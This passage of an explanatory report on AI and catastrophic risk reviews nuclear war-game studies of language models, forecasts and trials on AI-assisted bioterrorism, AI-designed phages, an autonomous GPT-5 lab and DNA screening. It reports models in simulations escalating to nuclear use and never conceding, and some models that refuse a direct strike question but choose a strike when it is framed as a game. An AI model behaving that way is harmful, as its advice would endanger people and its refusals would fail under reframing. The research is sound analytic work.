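The rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that held back while its opponent escalated therefore lost ground every turn. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not count civilian deaths. GPT-5.2 held back in the games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. In the games with a deadline, it escalated much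 further and won six of eight. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the change in behaviour may partly reflect other differences between the scenarios.

Chance produced two of the three cases of all-out war, and Gemini deliberately chose the third. To represent miscommunication or technical failure, the game replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one with a probability of 5 to 15 percent. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the game raised both to all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne nevertheless describes GPT as willing to go that far. It also points out that both games ended at once, so neither side could respond to the accident.

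The accident rule does not as easily explain why the models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when they were losing. Their mildest action was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of their choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and attacks.

### Single questions instead of long games

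The largest test of this kind found much lower rates. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Most of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

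Part of the gap between 1.9 percent and Payne's 95 percent arises because the first figure is a share of choices and the second is a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn. If each of 31 choices had an independent 1.9 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include at least one such choice. The rest presumably comes from the different models, the opponent's moves and the rewards for escalation.

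The answers were also unstable. When the escalation questions were repeated five times with only the order of the options changed, all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of them. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Differences between countries could make strategic sense, but the test doesn't show whether they do.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same imaginary dispute, with the same nine rounds of history, and changed only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike but would make that choice when it was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave in another.

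### How the models compare with people

None of these experiments had human players facing the same nuclear choices, so they can't show that AI is more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. The closest comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 48 teams totaling 214 national security specialists advised a US president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. Three OpenAI models simulated teams playing the same game. The available actions ranged from diplomacy to an invasion but did not include nuclear weapons.

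The models chose about half of the 21 actions as often as the specialists did. Two of the three models made more use of an AI weapon for automated targeting, but all three were more likely than the specialists to hold fire unless fired upon, so the differences were not all towards aggression. The simulated players also agreed with one another far too easily. Whether the researchers described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a good reason not to substitute a simulated team for a real one.

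*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between language models provide evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would behave. It also suggests that the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, and contains much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models on different texts.

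Their main point is right, and it limits what can be concluded from Payne's results. A 95 percent rate in his game is not an estimate of real-world probability. A different design can also produce different outcomes. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations that most often ended in stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage.

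The experiments are more informative about whether a model would be a reliable adviser. A model whose recommendation changes when someone repeats the question is a poor guide in a crisis, whether or not its advice is aggressive. A leader who receives only one answer wouldn't see the inconsistency. Staff could ask several times, vary the wording and report any disagreement, but they would need time and would have to know that these checks were necessary.

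### Why there is no sound probability

None of these studies provides a sound expert estimate of the probability of an AI-related nuclear war. The war games measure how often models make certain choices, but no one knows in how many real crises a leader would ask a model and follow its advice. The RAND work that Miles reported in 2018 described what was conceivable by 2040 and gave no probability.

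Estimates of the risk of nuclear war are already very uncertain. Maas and colleagues describe attempts to combine the historical frequency of accidents and close calls with expert judgement, and note that even the people who build these models consider the results rough. Estimating the risk of AI-related nuclear war would also require defining "AI-related". If the term covered any war in which an officer had used AI to summarise reports, it could soon include nearly every war. It is more useful to estimate how much a particular use of AI adds to the baseline risk.

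### Commitments to human control

Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, all but Israel and North Korea have made some kind of statement that people will keep control of decisions to use them, according to Jensen and colleagues.

The best-known commitment came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the United States and China had jointly said so. The statement is not a treaty and includes no way to verify compliance. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a legally non-binding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but several nuclear-armed states, including the United States, voted against it.

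These commitments are easy to make because few states appear to want an AI that can order a launch. They cover the last of the six routes but not most of the others. A president who personally decides to launch, relying on an AI's assessment that missiles are on their way, would still satisfy the Lima statement. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France used broader language that also covered actions critical to informing such a decision. This language comes closer to addressing the problem Petrov faced, but it doesn't specify how much time the person must have or what independent evidence must be available.

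## Expert forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

Specialists have estimated the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, but they have not produced sound estimates for AI-related nuclear war. In a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a particular test.

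### What the experts forecast

The forecasts are for the year 2028. Participants first estimated the risk without any added assumptions, then again for thirteen scenarios, each assuming that large language models had achieved a stated result in the first quarter of 2026. In a separate exercise, they assumed that AI had already enabled some share of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and said how much various safeguards would help.

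| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3 percent |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5 percent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25 percent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do so, but strict safeguards are in place | 0.4 percent |

Oddly, participants gave a higher forecast for the virology test than for the influenza scenario. A good test score suggests that AI could help people in a laboratory, while the influenza scenario assumes that half of non-experts can already do much of the hardest work. The difference between the two medians is only 0.25 percentage points and may be noise. Participants may also have taken the test result as a sign that AI had advanced in many other ways. The exact figure of 1.5 percent therefore deserves little weight. The general size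 of the rise is more reliable because several other scenarios produced a similar one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'. It gives a 95 percent confidence interval around each expert median, which shows how precisely the survey estimates the median, not how much individual experts disagreed. They probably disagreed a lot. In a later survey by the institute, a quarter of the forecasters put the baseline risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more.

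The later survey also defined "human-caused" to include laboratory accidents. If participants in the 2025 study understood the term the same way, part of their 0.3 percent estimate reflects the risk of laboratory accidents rather than terrorism.

### AI had already passed the virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in laboratory work. Its makers wrote it with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Most participants in the FRI study thought AI would not match the best team on the test until after 2030, but FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. FRI thinks AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

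Someone who gave that conditional forecast, and then learned only that the condition was true, should raise their estimate to 1.5 percent. But the participants would also learn that they had been wrong about the test. The 1.5 percent figure may be too low if they had underestimated AI in general, or too high if they had overestimated how much skill the test requires, since a pass would then be weaker evidence of AI's abilities than they thought.

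The baseline is also out of date, because a consistent forecaster would have weighted the two conditional forecasts by the chance *p* that AI passes in time:

*0.3 = p × 1.5 + (1 − p) × risk if AI doesn't pass*

The risk if AI doesn't pass can't be negative, so *p* can't be more than 20 percent. If *p* was 10 percent, the forecaster thought the risk without a pass was about 0.17 percent. A forecaster with these figures had therefore assumed that AI would probably fail, and would need to reconsider all the figures. Group medians don't have to fit this equation exactly, because different people may be in the middle for each question.

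*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a more general reason for caution. It considers mapping AI capabilities directly to risk infeasible because the links between them are too complex. Experts following its procedure instead infer what else an AI could probably do if it solved tasks of a given difficulty. Their forecasts are therefore judgements about everything that tends to accompany a score on those tasks.

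Nobody appears to have repeated the FRI study with the same questions. The closest study is *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 percent. Three months later, 65 of the participants answered again after learning that a laboratory trial had found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 AI. Their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

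These forecasters were different people, and they answered a slightly different question, which also counted outbreaks that cause at least $1 trillion in damage. If anything, that broader definition should have raised the forecast. Some of the forecasters may not have known about o3's result. Still, there is no sign that the group as a whole moved its forecast to 1.5 percent once AI had met the condition.

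The forecasters expected more risk if AI gave people practical skill. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent of novices with AI completed the laboratory tasks, compared with 5 percent of those without it, the median forecast rose to 0.7 percent. At a success rate of 50 percent it rose to 1.3 percent, close to the 1.25 percent that the earlier group gave for the influenza scenario. Forecasters thus seem to agree more about how practical ability would affect the risk than about what a test score implies about it.

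### Righetti's model of lone attackers

A forecast of the overall risk of an epidemic doesn't show which step AI makes easier. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that the evidence at the time did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. It called for analysing the whole chain, including materials, specialised skills and laboratories, instead of testing only AI knowledge.

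*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) analyses such a chain for "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Luca Righetti, a GovAI researcher who also worked on the FRI study, defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. He leaves out states, larger groups and agents such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person, so he suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

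An undated web summary from GovAI estimates that the yearly probability might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, while the full PDF gives a rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. The PDF's figures are the better ones to use because it is probably the later version, as it acknowledges peer reviewers and cites a White House plan from July 2025. The summary's percentages also appear in the PDF, but as the median estimates of the people who reviewed the model.

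The higher probability applies if AI crosses two thresholds. In a randomised trial, AI would have to enable an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. A panel of experts would also have to judge that AI helps produce satisfactory plans for an attack. Righetti assumes that nobody introduces new safeguards in response.

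For each group of people, the model multiplies five numbers:

*yearly probability = people × share with the laboratory ability × share who get past detection × share who try in a year × chance that an attempt starts an epidemic*

He puts the last factor at 20 percent for everyone. The table's final column is the product of his rounded estimates, and the arrows show the change when AI crosses both thresholds.

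| Group | People | Have the laboratory ability | Get past detection | Try each year, per million | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.12% → 0.24% |
| STEM bachelor's degrees | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 33% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.04% → 0.87% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 33% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01% → 0.26% |

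For example, after AI has crossed the thresholds, 11 percent of the 20 million people with STEM bachelor's degrees have the laboratory ability, and a third of those would get past detection, which leaves 726,000. If 0.06 per million of them try each year, there are 0.044 attempts a year, or about one every 23 years. A fifth of the attempts start an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic from this group is about 0.87 percent.

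The groups add up to 0.17 percent without AI and 1.4 percent with it. Righetti gets 0.15 and 1.05 percent because he runs simulations that draw each factor from a range. (His table labels the detection figures as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the totals fit much better if they are the share who get through.)

AI changes the likely attacker as well as the risk. Without AI, about 70 percent of the risk comes from the small group of trained biologists, whereas with AI more than 60 percent comes from the far larger group of people with bachelor's degrees.

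The result also depends on the assumption that the two less trained groups become twice as likely to try. If they tried no more often than before, the total with AI would be about 0.8 percent instead of 1.4 percent. More people would plausibly try once success looked achievable, but a trial of laboratory skill can't measure that.

Righetti's 90 percent intervals are 0.02 to 1.4 percent without AI and 0.15 to 13 percent with it, so they overlap considerably. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1 percent without AI and 0.6 percent with it, with an interval of 0.1 to 3.3 percent for the higher figure.

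### From probability to expected deaths

Expected deaths are the probability of an epidemic multiplied by the average number of people it would kill. Righetti's estimate for an epidemic that takes off is 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. A simple multiplication gives

*without AI: 0.15% × 2.5 million = 3,750 deaths a year*

*with AI: 1.05% × 2.5 million = 26,250 deaths a year*

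Righetti reports much lower totals, 2,000 and 14,000, and the difference between them is his figure of 12,000 additional deaths a year. His totals are the medians of the simulations. A few simulations combine a high probability with a very deadly epidemic, which raises the average far more than the median. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, as his intervals suggest, the average is about four times the median, and AI would add nearly 50,000 expected deaths a year.

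Righetti equates the 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion in damage, or a little over $8 million per death, and notes that this matches the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities. But this figure is an average across years. In about 99 years out of 100 no such epidemic would happen, and one that killed 2.5 million people would cost about $20 trillion at the same rate. GovAI's $100 billion threshold for a grid attack is the damage from a single successful attack, so the two figures measure different things.

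The same calculation works for the FRI forecast of a rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, or 1.2 percentage points. If every epidemic killed the minimum of 100,000 people, the rise would add 1,200 expected deaths a year. With Righetti's figure of 2.5 million, it would add 30,000. The survey question set only a minimum, so the forecasts don't show which figure is closer.

In a more dangerous scenario, AI also helps attackers identify viruses that could cause an epidemic. Righetti's middle estimate then rises to 50,000 deaths a year, with an interval from 3,000 to nearly a million.

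### How well the estimates hold up

The two estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Righetti co-authored the FRI study, and FRI helped him survey his reviewers. The same mistake, for example about how often people attempt such attacks, could affect both estimates.

The historical record can't settle the matter, because it is compatible with both of Righetti's figures. No lone attacker is known to have caused an epidemic. The anthrax letters of 2001 used an agent that isn't contagious, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, was too large to count as a lone attacker. If the true risk were 0.15 percent a year, the chance of going fifty years without such an epidemic would be 93 percent, and at 1 percent a year it would still be 61 percent.

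Accidents make the history of human-caused epidemics harder to interpret. Righetti lists the 1977 Russian flu as a possible accidental release. If it was one and killed more than 100,000 people, there has been one such epidemic in about fifty years, which would suggest a rate of roughly 2 percent a year, well above the median expert's baseline. Laboratories may be safer now, but counting this one disputed case would raise the historical estimate from zero to more than the forecast for a world with advanced AI.

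The steps in an attack may also depend on one another. Suppose a tenth of would-be attackers can do the laboratory work and a tenth can avoid detection. If these abilities are unrelated, 1 percent of would-be attackers can do both, but if the same people have both, 10 percent can. AI could strengthen that link, because someone who is good at using AI for one step is probably good at using it for the others. Righetti's interviewees compared the existing barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that let some attacks through. Removing two barriers can raise the risk by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone.

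Motive, by contrast, may lower the risk. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the average US mass shooter as a man in his mid-thirties without particular expertise or resources, and asks whether he would choose a biological weapon over a gun if he could. If people who want to kill at random are unusually unlikely to spend months in a laboratory, a model that ignores this difference will overestimate the risk. Righetti partly allows for this by giving each group its own rate of attempts, but those rates are less than one in a million and are based on very few cases.

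Another weakness is that the experts may not be representative. *We don't know how concerned experts are*, a forum post, reports that FRI invited about 1,500 people to the 2025 study and only 46 experts finished it. The invitation said it would take 5 to 15 hours. People who already worry about engineered epidemics are probably more willing to spend that long on the subject, which would push the median up. This is less of a concern because the superforecasters, whom FRI chose for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, gave similar answers. The post treats a 2026 survey, in which 13 of 25 invited biosecurity experts took part, as more reliable. But 13 people are also too few to represent the profession, and the survey recorded their concern rather than their probability estimates.

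Few people understand both biology and AI, and a better response rate wouldn't change that. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on AI risk estimates named this shortage as a limitation, along with the cost of expert elicitation. Forecasters in FRI's two surveys both underestimated and overestimated AI. They expected it to pass a written virology test years later than it did, but greatly overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

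Very small probabilities are hard to judge even for someone who knows both fields, because few people have experience that would help them distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. In the later FRI survey, the upper quartile of forecasts was 1 percent a year, 200 times the lower quartile of 0.005 percent. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the lower figure means 125 expected deaths a year and the upper figure means 25,000.

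The range narrowed considerably in the second round. By then the participants had seen one another's forecasts and the result of the laboratory trial, so conformity may explain some of the narrowing. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately ended with a median of 0.10 percent, half the whole group's median. They had shown that they understood how novices perform in a laboratory, but not that they could predict how many people will attempt an attack.

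### The estimated effect of safeguards

In the scenario where half of non-experts could synthesise influenza, safeguards lowered the median expert's forecast from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, removing about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. At Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, safeguards would prevent about 21,000 expected deaths a year.

The forecast assumed two kinds of safeguard together. Leading AI models would have to be proprietary, so that nobody outside the company could download them, and companies would have to prevent "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Major economies would also require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and screen for suspicious orders. Screening can stop an attacker regardless of where the advice came from.

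The experts predicted the effects of these rules, so their forecast does not measure how well the safeguards work. It also provides little information about a partial version, such as screening that only some countries require. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* identifies the same two points for intervention, AI models and the supply of synthetic genetic material. It argues that current US measures are poorly equipped to prevent AI-enabled attacks and that no single measure will be enough.

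Specialised biological design tools could escape the rules on AI models altogether. Transformer reports that most of these tools are open-source and lack guardrails, and that nobody can withdraw a dangerous capability once it is online. A requirement to keep the leading language models proprietary would not cover these tools. An attacker who used one would still need to obtain the genetic material, however.

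## What laboratory experiments show about AI and biological risk

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's second survey lowered their estimates just after seeing the result of a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe that trial, the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners do hands-on biology, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They found no significant benefit, but so few people finished the work that the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

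### The trial with 153 novices

The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

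Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks represented stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants worked with a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells and that causes no known disease. The AI companies' safety filters were off, so refusals would not hide what the models could do. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each one came from.

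The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2 percent (4 of 77) | 6.6 percent (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7 percent | 62.5 percent |

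Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. The AI group also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. AI seems to have helped people get started and make progress, but not to finish.

### Why a moderate effect remains possible

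The main comparison depends on nine successes across both groups, and one more in the AI group would have made the two groups almost equal. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the work was much harder than they expected. At the low rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise in completion from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

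The researchers also pooled results across all the tasks, which they had not planned to do before seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 percent of novices complete a task unaided, about 28 percent would complete it with AI according to this estimate, with an interval from 15 to 52 percent. The researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 86 percent.

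Very large effects look unlikely. The interval excludes the fivefold improvement that Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to imagine. The threshold in Righetti's model of lone attackers was an additional 10 percent of science graduates able to make a virus. A simple 95 percent interval for the difference between the two groups in the trial runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of his threshold, at least for beginners with eight weeks to work. (Righetti is also one of the trial's senior authors.)

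The trial's conditions were in some ways easier than those an attacker would face, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. They were also harder in some ways, because participants could not study at home or ask a knowledgeable friend, and had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

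### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

One of the trial's researchers writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that by the time the trial began, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The usual explanation for the gap between such scores and the trial's result is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people acquire by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. Some results from the trial support this explanation, including that both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone else do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model.

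But novices using AI also do worse than the latest models do alone. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that experts averaged 22 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent. Newer models may account for part of the gap between the last two results. Still, a beginner who can't tell a good answer from a bad one, or doesn't know what to ask next, won't get all the help a model could give. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model.

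The models also gave a lot of bad advice. Joe Torres, who led the trial, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the participants' chats and notebooks. The paper concentrates on the DNA assembly task, where participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable way to join them before doing any physical work.

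In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on part. But many had requested several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had made both choices correctly in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41 percent, instead of 21 percent.

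If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at that rate, there would have been about 25 successes, twice the actual number. This estimate may be too high because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the physical work. It still shows that part of the barrier was an error in reasoning, which a better model could correct. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found.

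Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the effect of better advice is unclear. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak safeguard in any case, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the novices without AI grew cells. But more than nine in ten in each group failed to complete the core sequence, even though they were given a laboratory and materials.

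Newer tests suggest that the models' judgement still lags behind their knowledge. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41 percent of the criteria, which the researchers based on what the laboratory had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it, though a beginner would struggle to supply such hints. The test is small, each agent attempted each task once, and a laboratory's decision isn't always the best one.

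OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a test of 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. Older tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, and OpenAI thinks these may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images that people deal with in a laboratory. This is another reason to expect that high scores on older tests overstate how much AI helps with practical laboratory work.

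### Viruses designed by AI

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI could help people make an existing virus, which is a different problem from designing a new one. The closest published work on design concerns bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. It appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Science* in August 2026.

King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. These models learn patterns from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns from text. They generated thousands of candidate genomes, from which the researchers selected nearly 300. The researchers built 285 of these, and 16 (5.6 percent) produced working viruses, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026).

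Some of the 16 phages outcompeted the natural virus in the laboratory. A mixture of them also overcame two strains of bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, but a mixture of similar natural phages could not. One of the 16 contained a protein from a distant relative that human engineers had tried and failed to make work in this virus, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*.

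The researchers used a natural phage, ΦX174, as a template for the models' designs. It has only 11 genes and about 5,400 DNA letters, and biologists have studied it for decades. The researchers gave the models extra training on about 15,000 sequences from the same family of viruses. They also did much of the work themselves. They chose the target, decided which features a plausible genome should have, and wrote their own gene-finding software when six standard tools failed to identify all 11 genes. They also developed the laboratory procedure for testing so many designs.

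Critics dispute that these viruses are new. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, compares the work to training a model on thousands of poems, including many copies of one famous poem, and then asking for that poem by its opening line. The designs differ from the closest natural strain by 67 to 392 mutations (Financial Express, *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature*), or very roughly 1 to 7 percent of the genome.

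A more useful objection, from a review of the preprint on the open peer review site PREreview, is that the researchers didn't compare the models with simpler methods. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much the AI contributed. Random changes would probably have done far worse. If each of 67 random mutations had a 10 percent chance of being fatal, fewer than one design in 1,000 would survive. But a fairer comparison would be with a simple program that recombines variations from the virus's natural relatives, since evolution has already tested those. It's unclear whether a success rate of 5.6 percent would be impressive by that standard.

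As precautions, King and colleagues worked with a phage and a harmless strain of bacteria, and they left viruses known to infect humans, animals or plants out of the training data, Financial Express reports. Another developer could choose not to take these precautions.

The phage result in *Science* suggests that AI can write a complete, working genome for a small and very well-understood virus when given a template, but it is limited evidence about human disease. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, finds no published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen and an experiment confirmed that it worked. The phage researchers could tolerate a 94 percent failure rate because they could safely test hundreds of designs on bacteria, but no comparable test exists for how a disease would spread among people.

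### An AI model in charge of experiments

A robotic laboratory could, in principle, do the lab work in place of an unskilled beginner. In the best-documented case, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. They wanted to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply, using a mixture of cell components instead of living cells, and the work involved no virus.

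GPT-5 designed a set of mixtures, and software checked that they made scientific sense and that the machines could run them. Robots then ran the experiments and returned the measurements to GPT-5, which designed the next set. No person had to approve each design, so this was closed-loop control. Over six rounds and about six months, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. The cost of the protein fell to $422 per gram, 40 percent below the previous record of $698, and the yield rose by 27 percent.

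People still prepared the materials and loaded and unloaded the machines. They had also chosen the problem, the measure of success and the limits on GPT-5's work. Buntz (2026) explains in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the largest improvement came in the third round, when GPT-5 gained internet access and data analysis tools. Ginkgo's staff also improved the DNA template and the cell extract in that round, so nobody can tell how much of the 40 percent improvement is due to GPT-5 and how much to better ingredients.

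Automation removes some of the constraints that caused the novices to fail. A robot doesn't depend on a person's manual skill, can repeat a procedure thousands of times, and records what it did. An AI model that processes every result can also learn from failures faster than a person who attends one session a day. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes similar systems in protein engineering, where design, construction and testing increasingly form a continuous loop.

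Someone still has to obtain the materials and have access to the machines, and automation does not make living cells grow faster. The method also works only for properties that a machine can measure quickly, such as the brightness of a fluorescent protein, which is unusually easy to measure. Misuse may even be easier to stop in a robotic laboratory than at a university bench, because the laboratory's owner decides whose experiments to run and has a record of every design. That advantage depends on the owner checking the experiments, and it would weaken if the equipment became cheap enough for anyone to buy.

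### How developers classify the risk

AI companies have to decide which safeguards a model needs before anyone has settled these questions. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This is a weaker claim than saying that the models do help, and the trial doesn't contradict it, because Hong and colleagues couldn't rule out a doubling of success.

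Anthropic's 2026 risk classifications distinguish between non-novel weapons, which use existing agents, and novel ones. The distinction is sensible because the two require different abilities and the evidence for them differs. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* draws a similar line. It describes lower barriers for inexperienced people as the most immediate danger, and the design of new pathogens as the danger with the worst long-term consequences.

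There is some outside confirmation that models can provide the written knowledge relevant to non-novel weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria, according to Hindustan Times. The evidence that this knowledge helps people do the physical work is much weaker, and comes mostly from a trial of models that are now more than a year old. The participants were beginners, so the trial provides no evidence about trained biologists, who would recognise more of the models' mistakes and might benefit more.

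The phage study is the nearest public evidence on novel weapons, but a phage is very different from a human pathogen. The study also relied on specialised DNA models and an expert team, so it is weak evidence of what a general chatbot would enable a beginner to do. No published physical trial confirms a developer's classification of a 2026 model in either category. Extra safeguards can still be justified without such a trial, since waiting for proof would mean releasing a model before learning about its dangers.

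### DNA synthesis screening

Most laboratories order synthetic genetic material from specialised companies, which gives those companies a chance to stop dangerous orders. In DNA synthesis screening, a company compares each order with databases of known threats and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for it.

US law only partly requires this checkpoint. Federal rules improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind all private suppliers, according to the Belfer Center. The center recommends screening every order longer than 50 DNA or RNA letters, verifying every customer, and requiring companies to report customers who fail the check. In a commentary published alongside the phage study in August 2026, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University also called for replacing voluntary safeguards with legally required screening, Xinhua reports.

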